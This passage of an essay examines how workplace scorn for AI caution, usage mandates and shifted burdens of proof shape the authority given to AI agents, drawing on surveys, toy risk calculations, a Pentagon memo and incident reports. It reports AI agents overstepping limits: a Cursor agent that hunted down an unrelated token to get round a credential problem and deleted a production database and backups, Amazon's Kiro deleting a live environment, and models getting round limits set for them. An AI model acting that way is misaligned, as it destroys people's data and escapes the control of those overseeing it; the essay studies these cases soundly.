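*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes the second survey, by a firm called Movchan Agency. In it, 82% of people who work on AI said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% said they feared the industry would blacklist them, and 40% feared losing equity in their company.

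The 82% includes anyone who even once in their career kept quiet about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy, such as an inflated sales figure. Some of them may have said nothing in a meeting but written to their manager that afternoon. Movchan Agency published the survey on its own blog, and a firm that wants press coverage benefits from a striking number. Still, the reasons people gave are informative, because equity and a good reputation in a small industry are a lot to lose. The same survey found that 72% would support a pause on AI capability. If that is roughly right, pluralistic ignorance is likely at AI companies, though to detect it the surveyors would have had to ask people what they thought their colleagues believed.

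### The penalty for using AI

People also lose standing for using AI, and the evidence for this is better. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants. People expected others to think them less competent and less motivated if they used AI, and others did. An earlier presentation of the work, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), describes a hiring task in which participants had a real incentive to choose well. Those who did not use AI themselves hired AI users less often.

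Other researchers have found the same penalty in different settings. In *Research: The hidden penalty of using AI at work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) report that reviewers of identical code rated an engineer's competence 9% lower on average when they believed the engineer had used AI. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people read fictional advertisements for family doctors and were less willing to see a doctor who used AI than one who never did. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* found that people give less help to colleagues who work with AI. HR Dive describes a survey of 1,100 American professionals in which more than 80% thought a supervisor sincere if AI had helped only a little with a message, compared with 40% to 52% if AI had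 done much of the writing.

These findings seem at first to conflict with the idea that workplaces punish caution about AI. If colleagues look down on people who use AI, we would expect them to like someone who hesitates to use it.

Part of the answer is that the two penalties are for different things. An AI user appears to have avoided effort, while someone who objects to an agent's permissions appears to be holding up other people's work, and a manager can easily dislike both.

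The penalties also depend on where people work and what they are doing. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* reports that in Reif and colleagues' experiments, the penalty disappeared when the job was digital and clearly suited to AI, and frequent users of AI were less inclined to think other users lazy. *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, from the software company Atlassian, describes the company's experiment with nearly 1,000 American office workers. They were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for a prominent project if the colleague had disclosed using AI, even though the work was the same. But in companies that celebrate AI, the impression of laziness almost vanished. Caution is presumably least welcome in those companies, so the penalty for caution may be strongest where the penalty for using AI is weak, and vice versa.

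Some employees will nevertheless face both, for instance if their managers are enthusiastic about AI and their peers are contemptuous of it. Their safest course is to use AI and say nothing about using it or about what goes wrong. An employee who has hidden her use of an AI tool can't easily report its mistakes, because the report would reveal that she used it. HRreview reports that 16% of employees use tools their employer has explicitly banned, and these employees have even more reason to keep quiet. Waiting to confess may make things worse, since the research behind the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* suggests that trust falls further when others find out for themselves. So stigma against AI users can suppress warnings about AI, which gives people who want to hear more of those warnings a reason to oppose the stigma.

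Researchers could use Atlassian's design to test whether people penalize caution. They would describe a colleague who wants to deny an AI agent access to a database, vary whether the company mocks such people, and ask participants whom they would recommend for the next project. Experiments about AI already support the claim that people mark down AI users. Until somebody runs this experiment, the claim that they also mark down those who warn about AI rests on correlations from other kinds of work and on what employees say they fear.

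### How a penalty changes the decision

Even without knowing how large the penalty for caution is, one can calculate what a penalty of a given size would do. Suppose that giving the agent authority over the database would benefit the shop by *B*, that a failure would cost it *L*, and that *p* is the probability of failure. On average the shop gains *B* − *pL* by granting the authority and nothing by refusing, so it should grant it when

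*p* < *B*/*L*.

If *B* is $20,000 and *L* is $1 million, the shop should accept a risk of failure of up to 2%.

But the shop's manager makes the decision, and she expects to lose *K* in standing or pay if she refuses. She compares *B* − *pL* with −*K* and grants the authority when *p* < (*B* + *K*)/*L*. If *K* is also 20, her limit is 4%. If, besides this, customers or her successor would bear half of the loss from a failure, she divides by 500 instead of 1,000 and her limit rises to 8%.

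At a risk of 6%, the shop loses 40 on average by granting the authority, since it gains 20 and has an expected loss of 60. The manager counts the full gain but only 30 of the expected loss, so for her, granting the authority means losing 10. She would lose 20 by refusing, so she grants it.

Other arrangements push the limit the other way.

| What the manager faces | Calculation | She grants authority below |
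|---|---|---|
| The shop's full benefit and loss | 20 / 1,000 | 2% |
| A penalty of 20 for refusing | (20 + 20) / 1,000 | 4% |
| The same penalty, and half the loss | (20 + 20) / 500 | 8% |
| The same penalty, half the loss and half the benefit | (10 + 20) / 500 | 6% |
| A penalty of 10 for granting | (20 − 10) / 1,000 | 1% |
| No penalty, but the whole loss and a quarter of the benefit | 5 / 1,000 | 0.5% |

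The last two rows describe managers who are too cautious. One works among people who despise AI, and the other would take the blame for an accident but get little credit for the hours the agent saves. Both would turn down an agent with a 1% risk of failure, even though it would earn the shop 10 on average.

A penalty for caution doesn't change the decision when the risk is far from the limit. A manager will grant the authority if she thinks the agent has a 0.1% chance of failing and refuse if she thinks it has a 30% chance, whether or not anyone calls her timid. With a penalty of 20 and no other distortion, scorn changes the decision only when the risk is between 2% and 4%. How often scorn matters depends on how many real decisions involve risks near the limit.

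### What silence does to the estimate of risk

The manager also needs an estimate of *p*, and she relies largely on her staff for it. If they keep their worries to themselves, her estimate will be wrong even if she doesn't care what people call her.

Suppose that 5% of the systems companies consider are unsafe, meaning they will fail if given authority, and the rest are safe. Staff notice warning signs in 80% of the unsafe systems and 10% of the safe ones. For 1,000 systems, the numbers are as follows.

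| | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice a warning sign | 40 | 95 |
| Staff notice nothing | 10 | 855 |
| Total | 50 | 950 |

If staff report every sign, managers hear nothing about 865 systems, of which 10 are unsafe. A system that no one has reported then has a 1.2% chance (10/865) of being unsafe. This is below the shop's 2% limit, so managers can safely treat silence as permission to go ahead.

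Now suppose that staff withhold three signs in four, whether the system is safe or not. They stay silent about 30 of the 40 unsafe systems in which they noticed something, and about 71 of the 95 safe ones. Added to the systems that showed no sign, that makes 40 unsafe systems and about 926 safe ones. Silence now means a risk of 40/966, or 4.1%. In general, if staff report a share *r* of the signs, the risk given silence is

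0.05(1 − 0.8*r*) / [0.05(1 − 0.8*r*) + 0.95(1 − 0.1*r*)].

It stays below 2% only if staff report at least about 80% of what they notice.

When staff report every warning sign, managers grant authority to the 865 systems that draw no warning. They gain $20,000 on each and lose $1 million on each of the ten that fail, for a net gain of $7.3 million. If staff withhold three signs in four and managers don't realise it, managers grant authority to 966 systems, of which 40 fail, for a net loss of about $20.7 million.

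Managers who do realise it know that silence means a 4.1% risk, so they should refuse every system, including the 950 safe ones. With full reporting, they would have refused only 95 safe systems. People who want AI systems to have more authority therefore have a strong interest in hearing objections, because a manager can act quickly on silence only if she has good reason to think that anyone who saw a danger would have spoken.

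The assumption that three signs in four never reach the manager is pessimistic if several people see each sign. If five engineers notice the same sign and each independently keeps quiet three times in four, all five stay silent only 24% of the time, and the risk when the manager hears nothing is 2.2%. But fear is rarely independent, because the engineers hear the same jokes and have the same boss, so what silences one will often silence the rest. For this reason, shared talk about caution could do more harm than private nervousness.

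### Whether a penalty filters out weak warnings

Some people will reply that a penalty for speaking up improves the quality of warnings, because only people who are fairly sure will speak. Without a penalty, staff will mention every passing worry, and managers will waste their time or stop listening. This argument is reasonable, and a similar one explains why courts sometimes make the losing side pay the winner's legal fees.

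Suppose 40 of the 1,000 systems show a strong sign of danger, and 30 of those are unsafe. Another 95 show a weak sign, and 10 of those are unsafe. A system with a strong sign then has a 75% chance of being unsafe, and one with a weak sign has about a 10.5% chance. If the penalty silences everyone who has seen only a weak sign and nobody who has seen a strong one, managers receive 40 warnings instead of 135, and 75% of them are correct instead of 30%.

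The managers also approve the 95 systems with weak signs. This avoids 85 false alarms at $20,000 each, saving $1.7 million. But it adds ten misses, each costing $1 million minus the $20,000 benefit, for a total of $9.8 million. The filter works exactly as its defenders hope, and the companies are still $8.1 million worse off, because even a weak warning indicated five times the risk they should accept. The filter would save money only if each weak warning cost more than about $85,000 to deal with.

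The balance changes when failures are cheap. If a failure costs $100,000, the acceptable risk is 20%, so a weak warning, which indicates a 10.5% risk, is no longer a reason to refuse. Silencing the weak warnings saves $1.7 million and costs only $800,000, because each of the ten missed failures costs $80,000 after subtracting the same $20,000 benefit. The reply is therefore sound for a mistaken postcode, but not for a deletion that no backup covers. Even when failures are cheap, a manager who can tell weak warnings from strong ones could listen to both and set the weak ones aside without penalizing anyone.

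The argument that penalizing warnings makes them more reliable also assumes that the penalty mostly silences people with weak evidence. MacMillan and colleagues found that rank and temperament predicted who warned, which suggests that who stays quiet depends less on evidence than the argument requires. A senior engineer with a vague worry may speak up while a new one with a log of failed tests stays quiet. If the penalty silences strong and weak warnings equally, the remaining warnings are no more reliable than before, and managers have lost most of the warnings they would have heard. One could test this by checking whether warnings are right more often in teams that penalize them more heavily.

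These calculations use invented numbers and several simplifying assumptions. They assume that managers know the benefits and losses and act on every warning they hear. If managers ignore warnings, silence does no extra harm. The calculations also treat authority as all or nothing, although the shop could let the agent act only after approval while the shop learns more. Finally, they assume that the manager depends on what staff tell her, but testing the agent on a copy of the database may reveal a fault that no one dared to mention.

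### An honest adviser who hides the truth

*Political Correctness* (2001), by the economist Stephen Morris, shows that an adviser may hide the truth even if she cares only about good decisions and nobody would punish her for speaking. In his example, a social scientist advising a policymaker on affirmative action believes that a policy is mistaken. A racist adviser would oppose it too, so if she says what she thinks, the policymaker may conclude that she is racist and disregard her later advice. She may therefore recommend the policy to keep her influence over later decisions that matter more.

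The same reasoning applies to the engineer at the shop. Suppose that her manager thinks there is an 80% chance that she is honest and a 20% chance that she is against AI and would object to anything. An honest engineer objects when she sees a warning sign, which in the numbers above happens with 13.5% of systems. If she objects, the probability that she is honest becomes

(0.8 × 0.135) / (0.8 × 0.135 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 35%.

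One sincere objection has reduced the engineer's credibility from 80% to 35%, though the manager has nothing against her and has reasoned correctly. If she expects a more dangerous proposal next month, she may stay quiet about this one so that the manager will believe her then.

As honest engineers stop objecting, speaking up looks even worse, because a larger share of those who still object really are against AI. In Morris's model, an adviser who cares enough about her future influence conveys no information to the policymaker, even though she only wants to help.

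In this account, rhetoric discourages objections by changing what the manager believes about people who object. If she thought that only one engineer in a hundred objected to everything, a sincere objection would lower the engineer's credibility only from 99% to 93%, and the engineer would have little reason to hold it back. Talk of "decels" and "blockers" makes people who object to everything seem common. A rule against retaliation, one of the usual remedies, would not help much here, because there is no retaliation to prevent.

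The model applies equally in reverse. If a safety committee suspects that enthusiasts have been taken in by the industry, an honest member who has tested an agent and found it reliable may hesitate to say so. If she votes to delay the agent to keep the committee's trust, her vote is a false alarm.

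## How organisations turn pressure to adopt into authority for AI

Scorn for caution changes an AI agent's permissions only if somebody acts on it, and in an organisation this tends to happen in stages. A leader announces that everyone must move faster. Managers set a target for using AI, and people who object leave or lose influence. Anyone who wants to restrict a system may then have to justify the restriction, and eventually agents get wider permissions by default. Organisations can skip stages or go through them in another order. Only the last two stages directly concern authority, and most of the evidence is about the others.

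### The Pentagon's memo

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the US Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War), sent its senior leaders a six-page AI strategy (US Department of War, 2026). He wants an "AI-first" force and names seven projects to set the pace. One gives commercial AI models to three million military and civilian staff. Another develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The first project is mainly about getting staff to adopt AI, while the second could give AI a great deal of authority, but Hegseth applies the same rules about speed to both.

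Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", he tells the department to eliminate whatever holds up data sharing, contracting, hiring, permission to run software on its networks, and "test and evaluation and certification". The blockers in the memo are procedures rather than people, and they are of very different kinds. A slow contracting office mostly causes delay, whereas testing is how the department finds out whether a system works. The label puts an officer who wants another month of tests in the same category as an official who delays an invoice.

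In a speech at SpaceX's headquarters, Hegseth extended the approach to "people and policies that block this progress". Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, an official report of the speech, paraphrases him as wanting to eliminate "naysayers", and explains that these are people whose own work is meant to put barriers in the way. The word "naysayers" may be Lopez's, but the explanation could easily describe a safety tester. Hegseth also said that the department now treats barriers, including those in testing, as "operational risks". Tests are meant to reduce operational risk, so the department is classing a precaution as a risk.

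The memo also backs this language with new powers. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in statute, including the department's own rules, and can escalate other obstacles for immediate resolution. Officials who refuse a data request from the department's chief AI office have seven days to justify the refusal to an under secretary. Hegseth also wants the newest models in use within 30 days of public release and makes this a primary criterion for buying them.

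The department's AI office must set "deployment velocity" metrics for the seven projects, report on them monthly, and rank a longer list of AI projects by speed and impact. Later funding will depend largely on figures for usage and effect on missions. Hegseth doesn't ask for a count of accidents or near misses. These measures penalise caution even if nobody on a project hears the word "blocker", because a project leader who spends a month on extra tests reports a slow month, and the figures won't include any accident that the tests prevent.

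Military exercises that "do not meaningfully incorporate AI and autonomous capabilities" similarly face a review of their funding. A review does not necessarily lead to a cut, and some commanders probably do leave AI out from habit. But exercises without AI let soldiers practise for when the system fails and give the department a baseline for judging AI-assisted ones. A commander who wants to run one for these reasons must now defend her budget.

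Hegseth justifies all this by arguing that the country is in a military race (a claim that needs separate treatment) and that slow procedures in a race can lead to deaths. If the department holds back a system that would have spotted an incoming missile, soldiers may die. A model that waits a year for approval may also be obsolete when it arrives. Hegseth still wants evidence, which he expects small teams to gather by trying systems in the field, getting feedback within days and learning from failures. His argument is strong for software that translates documents or drafts maintenance schedules.

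It is weaker as a general rule. Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being roughly the match between what a system does and what people intend. Whether that is true depends on the system. In the online shop's calculation, the acceptable probability of failure was the benefit divided by the loss. War raises the benefit of acting early, but it also raises the loss when an agent helps choose targets. If the benefit triples and the loss grows tenfold, the acceptable probability falls from 2% to 0.6%. Being at war therefore doesn't by itself determine whether the acceptable probability should rise or fall.

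The memo is good evidence of what Hegseth ordered, but it can't show which tests the board later waived or whether any tester kept quiet.

Within five months federal policy had become more cautious. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes an executive order of 2 June and a presidential memorandum of 6 June. Under the order, the National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough to need attention, and developers can choose to submit these for review before release. The memorandum still directs agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers", but it requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" across the national security agencies. In January, federal policy had listed test and evaluation among the areas where blockers were to be eliminated.

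Klare attributes the change partly to evidence that advanced models had got round the limits people set for them, and partly to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that proved very good at finding software flaws. A dispute with Anthropic also played a part. In February the company insisted that the Pentagon not use its models to govern autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts, and the two sides went to court. The June memorandum bans unlawful surveillance of citizens, but it also lets the government end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policy.

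So officials restored some of testing's standing while making the consequences worse for a supplier that refuses. Pressing suppliers in this way is defensible, because elected governments, not contractors, should decide how an army fights. Still, other suppliers can see what may happen to them if they refuse. The renewed support for testing is some evidence that official scorn for caution does not lock a policy in, since the same administration changed course once it learned more about what the models could do.

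### Usage targets

Many employers set targets for AI use. The best evidence on their effects comes from *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of a large Chinese medical-device company. In March 2025 the company gave its roughly 5,000 non-production employees an assistant that answers questions from internal documents. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The chief executive's office then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees received a warning the first time they missed the target and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if they missed it repeatedly.

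The mandate got people to try the tool. Another 31.2% of employees used it for the first time in April, and 9.1% more in May. But 12% of active users submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220, with a rush towards the end of each month. Gong and colleagues had access to the queries, 31% of which repeated an earlier query or had nothing to do with work.

After branches complained that 200 was too many, headquarters halved the target. Some branches switched at once, others later, and 15 kept the old target for the rest of the year, so the researchers could compare employees under the two targets in the same month. The lower target reduced usage by 29 queries per employee per month, and about 90% of the drop was in repeated or off-task queries. Sales staff's monthly sales rose by 7%. This is strong evidence that the first target was too high for this company, but it doesn't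 show that having no target would have been even better.

The assistant only answered questions, so none of this involved authority. The case is still relevant to silence, because the complaints reached headquarters and changed the rule. Headquarters hadn't examined the queries before it lowered the target, so without the complaints it would have seen only a usage count that looked like success.

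Requiring people to use AI can also help them judge it. Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI* describes an online education company whose sales staff made little use of an algorithm for matching prospective students with teachers. Researchers required staff to use it for a time. One of the researchers told CUHK Business School that they only wanted a fair test of the tool. They were surprised that staff kept using it afterwards. People who avoid a system have little evidence about it, and a temporary mandate can give them some, which also makes any warnings they give about the system more valuable.

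### Removing the people who object

Eric Vaughan, chief executive of the American software company IgniteTech, decided in early 2023 that AI threatened the company's existence. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *This CEO laid off nearly 80% of his staff* that Vaughan reserved every Monday for AI projects, with no customer calls or budget work, and spent 20% of payroll on training. Some employees refused to take part. Within about a year, the company had replaced nearly 80% of its staff.

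Vaughan was surprised that technical staff were the "most resistant" and that sales and marketing staff were keen. The technical staff talked about what AI couldn't do. Fear for their jobs or reluctance to learn may explain some of that, but they were also the people best placed to know AI's limits, and the models of early 2023 were much weaker than today's.

In Vaughan's defence, he offered training before he dismissed anyone, and he thinks the company would otherwise have drifted into irrelevance. By the end of 2024 the company had two new AI products awaiting patents, earnings before interest, tax and depreciation of nearly 75%, and a major acquisition. Vaughan told Lichtenberg that he would do it again but doesn't recommend that others replace 80% of their staff. In June 2026 he told a conference that if he had the time again he would start with the replacements (Stoller, 2026, *This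 tech CEO fired 80% of his workforce over AI resistance*).

The financial results are hard to interpret without a similar company that kept its staff for comparison. They also cannot show whether the objectors were right about particular systems. Vaughan says he came to recruit for belief because "changing minds was harder than adding skills". A workforce chosen that way will raise fewer objections whether or not its systems are safe, so managers can learn less from a lack of objections. But enthusiasts who use AI all day may find faults that someone who refuses to use it never would. The published accounts of the dismissals do not cover what IgniteTech's agents may do without approval.

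Employees can be discouraged from raising concerns about AI even when their company hasn't dismissed anyone for doing so. Built In's *Why Are Employees Pushing Back on Workplace AI?* recounts a Washington Post interview with a software engineer who feared being labelled a Luddite. He wanted to warn about risks such as AI exposing sensitive data, a specific danger that his employer could have checked. This is one man's account, but he directly describes how fear of the label leads to silence, which surveys rarely cover.

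### The burden of proof and the default

The burden of proof determines whether people must show that a system is safe before using it or that it is dangerous before stopping it. It matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the shop's engineers test their agent for a month and can say only that its probability of failure is between 1% and 4%, when the acceptable limit is 2%. The tests can't establish which side of the limit the agent is on, so it gets no authority if its supporters must show that it is below the limit, but gets authority if the cautious engineer must show that it is above. Engineers faced a similar reversal before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, when they had to show that the launch was unsafe rather than that it was safe.

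Shopify, which makes software for online shops, shifted the burden of proof in hiring. According to AI Central, teams had to prove that AI couldn't do a job before they could ask for a new employee, although the company quietly adjusted the policy because of a staff backlash. Proving that AI can't do something is difficult, particularly when a better model may come out next month. The policy covered staff numbers, not permissions, but it could still affect authority indirectly, because a team that does more work with fewer people has less time to approve what its AI agents do.

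Changing a default setting may be the most effective way to shift the burden of justification. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began defaulting new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans to a mode in which an automated check, instead of the user, reviews each action. In October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. Users can switch back, company administrators can fix a different mode for everyone, and Claude Code returns to manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. But requiring manual approval now takes a deliberate decision, as removing it did before, so a cautious engineer who wants the old setting at her company is the one asking for an exception.

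This did not require any customer to hear a slogan. Anthropic justified the change with its own tests, which deserve scrutiny because the company gains when customers use its agents more.

### Amazon's target and the Kiro outage

The Star's *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) reports that two senior vice presidents told Amazon staff in November 2025 that the company was making its own coding agent, Kiro, its recommended tool. Amazon has also set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. In mid-December, Kiro was involved in an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. These events make Amazon seem at first to be the clearest case of pressure to adopt AI leading to harmful authority.

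The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises what four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times. Engineers let Kiro make some changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the people who ran them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which they normally would have. Employees also described a second outage involving another AI tool, and one senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

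Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. It also said that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand, and that by default Kiro asks for permission before acting. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS event entirely false. It still added safeguards, including mandatory review by a colleague before anyone changes a live system, and told the Financial Times that it had also introduced staff training.

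Amazon's reply is partly convincing, because an engineer with the same access could have deleted the same environment. But user error and the AI can both be causes. The misconfigured role made the deletion possible, and the agent, according to employees, chose to delete the environment. A colleague's review would have guarded against both problems. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* quotes an engineer at another company who thought that nobody, human or AI, should have had that much access without such a review.

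Neither account links the usage target to Kiro's permissions. The employees did not say that anyone had widened Kiro's access to meet the target, and Amazon blamed a configuration mistake. The target also gave developers little reason to widen that access, because a developer who asks an AI tool one question a week counts towards the 80%. A general push for AI may have made engineers less careful about review. James Andersen, an analyst, told TechTarget that he had seen something similar at some of his clients, where developers under strain to deliver faster gave the AI "a bit too much latitude", but he said he was not talking about AWS.

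In 2026 Amazon began to rank employees by how many tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) they used. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* describes how some staff climbed the rankings by setting agents to work on unnecessary tasks. They used an internal tool whose agents can sort email and trigger the release of new code. An agent that runs unattended uses far more tokens than a person who asks a model questions, so ranking by tokens rewards employees for letting agents act, even when nobody needs the actions.

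This began after the Kiro outage, so it can't have caused the outage. Journalists have reported that it wasted computing, but not that it led to deleted systems. HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'* reports that Amazon then closed the leaderboard and a senior vice president told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". According to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, the company switched to measuring how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. That measure is harder to inflate with pointless work.

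In March 2026 Amazon's retail site had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but someone removed the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss the document. A senior vice president wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical systems. Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements. It said that only one incident involved AI tools, and that in this case an engineer had followed bad advice that a tool drew from an outdated internal page. If that is right, the tool contributed to an outage even though it had the lowest level of authority, which is to make suggestions.

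### Habit, convenience and trust

People may give agents more authority simply because they get used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new Claude Code users let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so these users had chosen to let it act without approval. Anthropic interprets the increase as trust building gradually, but notes that some users may just be adjusting the product to their preferences as they get to know it.

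Another possible explanation is that people who distrust the agent stop using it. Suppose each user either always approves everything automatically or never does, and 20 in 100 new users always do. If those 20 are 2.7 times as likely as the others to keep using the agent, their share among experienced users reaches 40% without anyone changing their mind. Both explanations probably contribute, and only data that follow the same people over time could separate them.

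Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they are still paying attention. They seem to have moved from approving each action to stepping in when something looks wrong, or, in the shop's terms, from "acts after approval" to "acts unless stopped". But part of the increase may arise because users who approve each action can refuse it, so they have less need to interrupt. Stepping in also works only if the user is watching and the damage is slow enough to stop.

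Convenience clearly matters too. Anthropic found that by June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off. Users approve nearly every request to take a single action, but they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, so they are willing to refuse when a question seems worth their time. In a test by the same company, people who were routinely approving requests caught few dangerous actions, so a routine approval step may look cautious but offer little protection.

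Convenience can lead people to give AI systems authority even without pressure from above. Nobody had ordered the engineer Alexey Grigorev to use AI. He was using Claude Code to update a website when a setup mistake on a new laptop led it to destroy the live site and a database with years of course data. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that Grigorev wrote he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and removed safety checks by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish. He recovered the data with help from AWS.

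The second accident happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a company that provides software for car-rental firms. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor, running on an Anthropic model, for a routine job in a staging environment, a copy used for testing. The agent had a problem with its credentials and looked for a way round it. According to *A 9-Second API Call Took Down a Startup's Saturday Morning Operations* (2026), it found an access token in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web domains, but it worked for any operation, including deletion. The agent deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to interrupt. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in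 9 Seconds* (2026).

Nobody has reported a mandate to use AI at PocketOS, and nobody there seems to have decided to give the agent authority to delete the database. The agent could do so because a token allowed more than the person who created it needed. The Kiro outage was similar if Amazon is right that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. In both cases, a culture that welcomed caution would have helped only if it had led someone to check the access.

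The PocketOS accident shows that this kind of accident can happen without pressure from above, but pressure might still make such accidents more common. To find out, researchers would need to compare how often agents have broad access at companies with usage targets and at similar companies without them. A collection of accidents can't provide this comparison because it leaves out agents with broad access that haven't deleted anything.

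### Mandates that backfired

By late 2026 journalists were reporting that many mandates had gone wrong. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a November Washington Post article on employers that require employees to use a set number of tokens or spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms. Arvind Karunakaran, a management researcher at Stanford, told the newspaper that employees can use many tokens without creating much value. In his research, mandates sometimes raised productivity at first, but employees later felt devalued and went through the motions. The article also cites a survey in which more than half of employees said they had less say over new technology than they wanted.

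Karunakaran's own study concerns what managers say when they introduce AI. Stanford HAI's *Want Employees to Embrace AI?* describes how he and two colleagues spent nearly two years observing two very similar divisions of a law firm, which had the same AI tool for drafting contracts. One manager presented it to paralegals as a way to work faster. The other asked paralegals which tasks bored them and what they had always wanted time for. Paralegals in the second division used the tool 58% more and experimented with it 70% more.

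This is some evidence that a manager's words can change how people use AI. But the second manager also gave the paralegals training, weekly lunches to share what they had learned, and time to explore, and Karunakaran says the words are empty without such support. Neither manager mocked caution, and the researchers measured the use of AI, not the authority given to it. If the result holds elsewhere, managers who want more adoption have a practical reason not to belittle people who hesitate.

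Employees who comply with pressure to use AI still risk losing their supervisors' trust. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. They trusted 68% of employees who hadn't used AI and 24% of those who had. The researchers found this loss of trust even at workplaces that encourage AI.

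Employers have eased the pressure to use AI mostly because of cost and poor work. Meta, which had counted AI use in performance reviews, dropped its leaderboard, and Uber capped each employee's spending on tokens at $1,500 a month (Landymore, 2026, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*). These changes reduce how much people use AI but don't change what AI systems are permitted to do, so an agent with a small budget can still delete a database.

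## Claims that AI is inevitable and that rivals will not wait

Hegseth's memo justifies speed by pointing to a military race, and managers use a similar argument when they tell staff to adapt or be left behind. The argument is that caution is pointless because AI will come whatever we do and rivals will use it. On this view, delay would lose us the benefits without reducing the danger, which comes from everyone's AI and not only ours.

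Someone can make this argument without calling anyone a doomer. If its premises are true, a cautious engineer might be right about every risk and still have no good reason to wait.

### Whether the technology will come anyway

The claim that AI is inevitable is probably true as a forecast about AI in general. Many companies build AI models, some let anyone download them, and no government could erase the knowledge of how to build more. But this does little to determine how much authority AI systems will have. Even if every online shop will eventually use AI agents, each shop still decides whether its agent may delete an account without approval. The timing of a technology and the amount of testing it gets can also vary, even when its arrival is certain.

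Leading AI executives often present AI as the natural result of centuries of progress. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) argues that this story can be used to dismiss calls for caution as "anti-progress". In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. One theme she identified was that AI is inevitable. William Dally of the chip company Nvidia said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, contrasted releasing AI gradually with building it in secret and releasing it all at once, which left out the option of not building it.

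Leach concludes that this belief narrowed what senators thought they could do. Her best example is Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings. He thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away and knew that some experts wanted a pause, but he said, "I don't think it's going to happen."

The hearings are good evidence that senators and industry witnesses talked about AI in the same way, but weaker evidence that the witnesses persuaded the senators. Senator Cory Booker used the image of the genie two hearings before Dally did, so he can't have got it from Dally. Blumenthal was also making a political forecast, and it was correct. His belief seems to have ruled out one policy and left others open, since in September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for advanced models.

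People who want more caution can also treat AI as inevitable. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that this assumption narrows debate on several sides. Accelerationists reject regulation, people who fear extinction push for centralised control, and some critics of the industry come to see reform as futile.

Leach notices a tension in the industry's testimony, which described AI as both unstoppable and so fragile that strict rules would stall it. The two claims are compatible if rules would stall American AI while other countries kept developing theirs. The argument against rules then depends on what rivals would do.

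### Whether rivals will wait

In American politics the rival is usually China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies have used this rivalry to argue against regulation. When California considered a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2017 Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun a huge project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as skilled people. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

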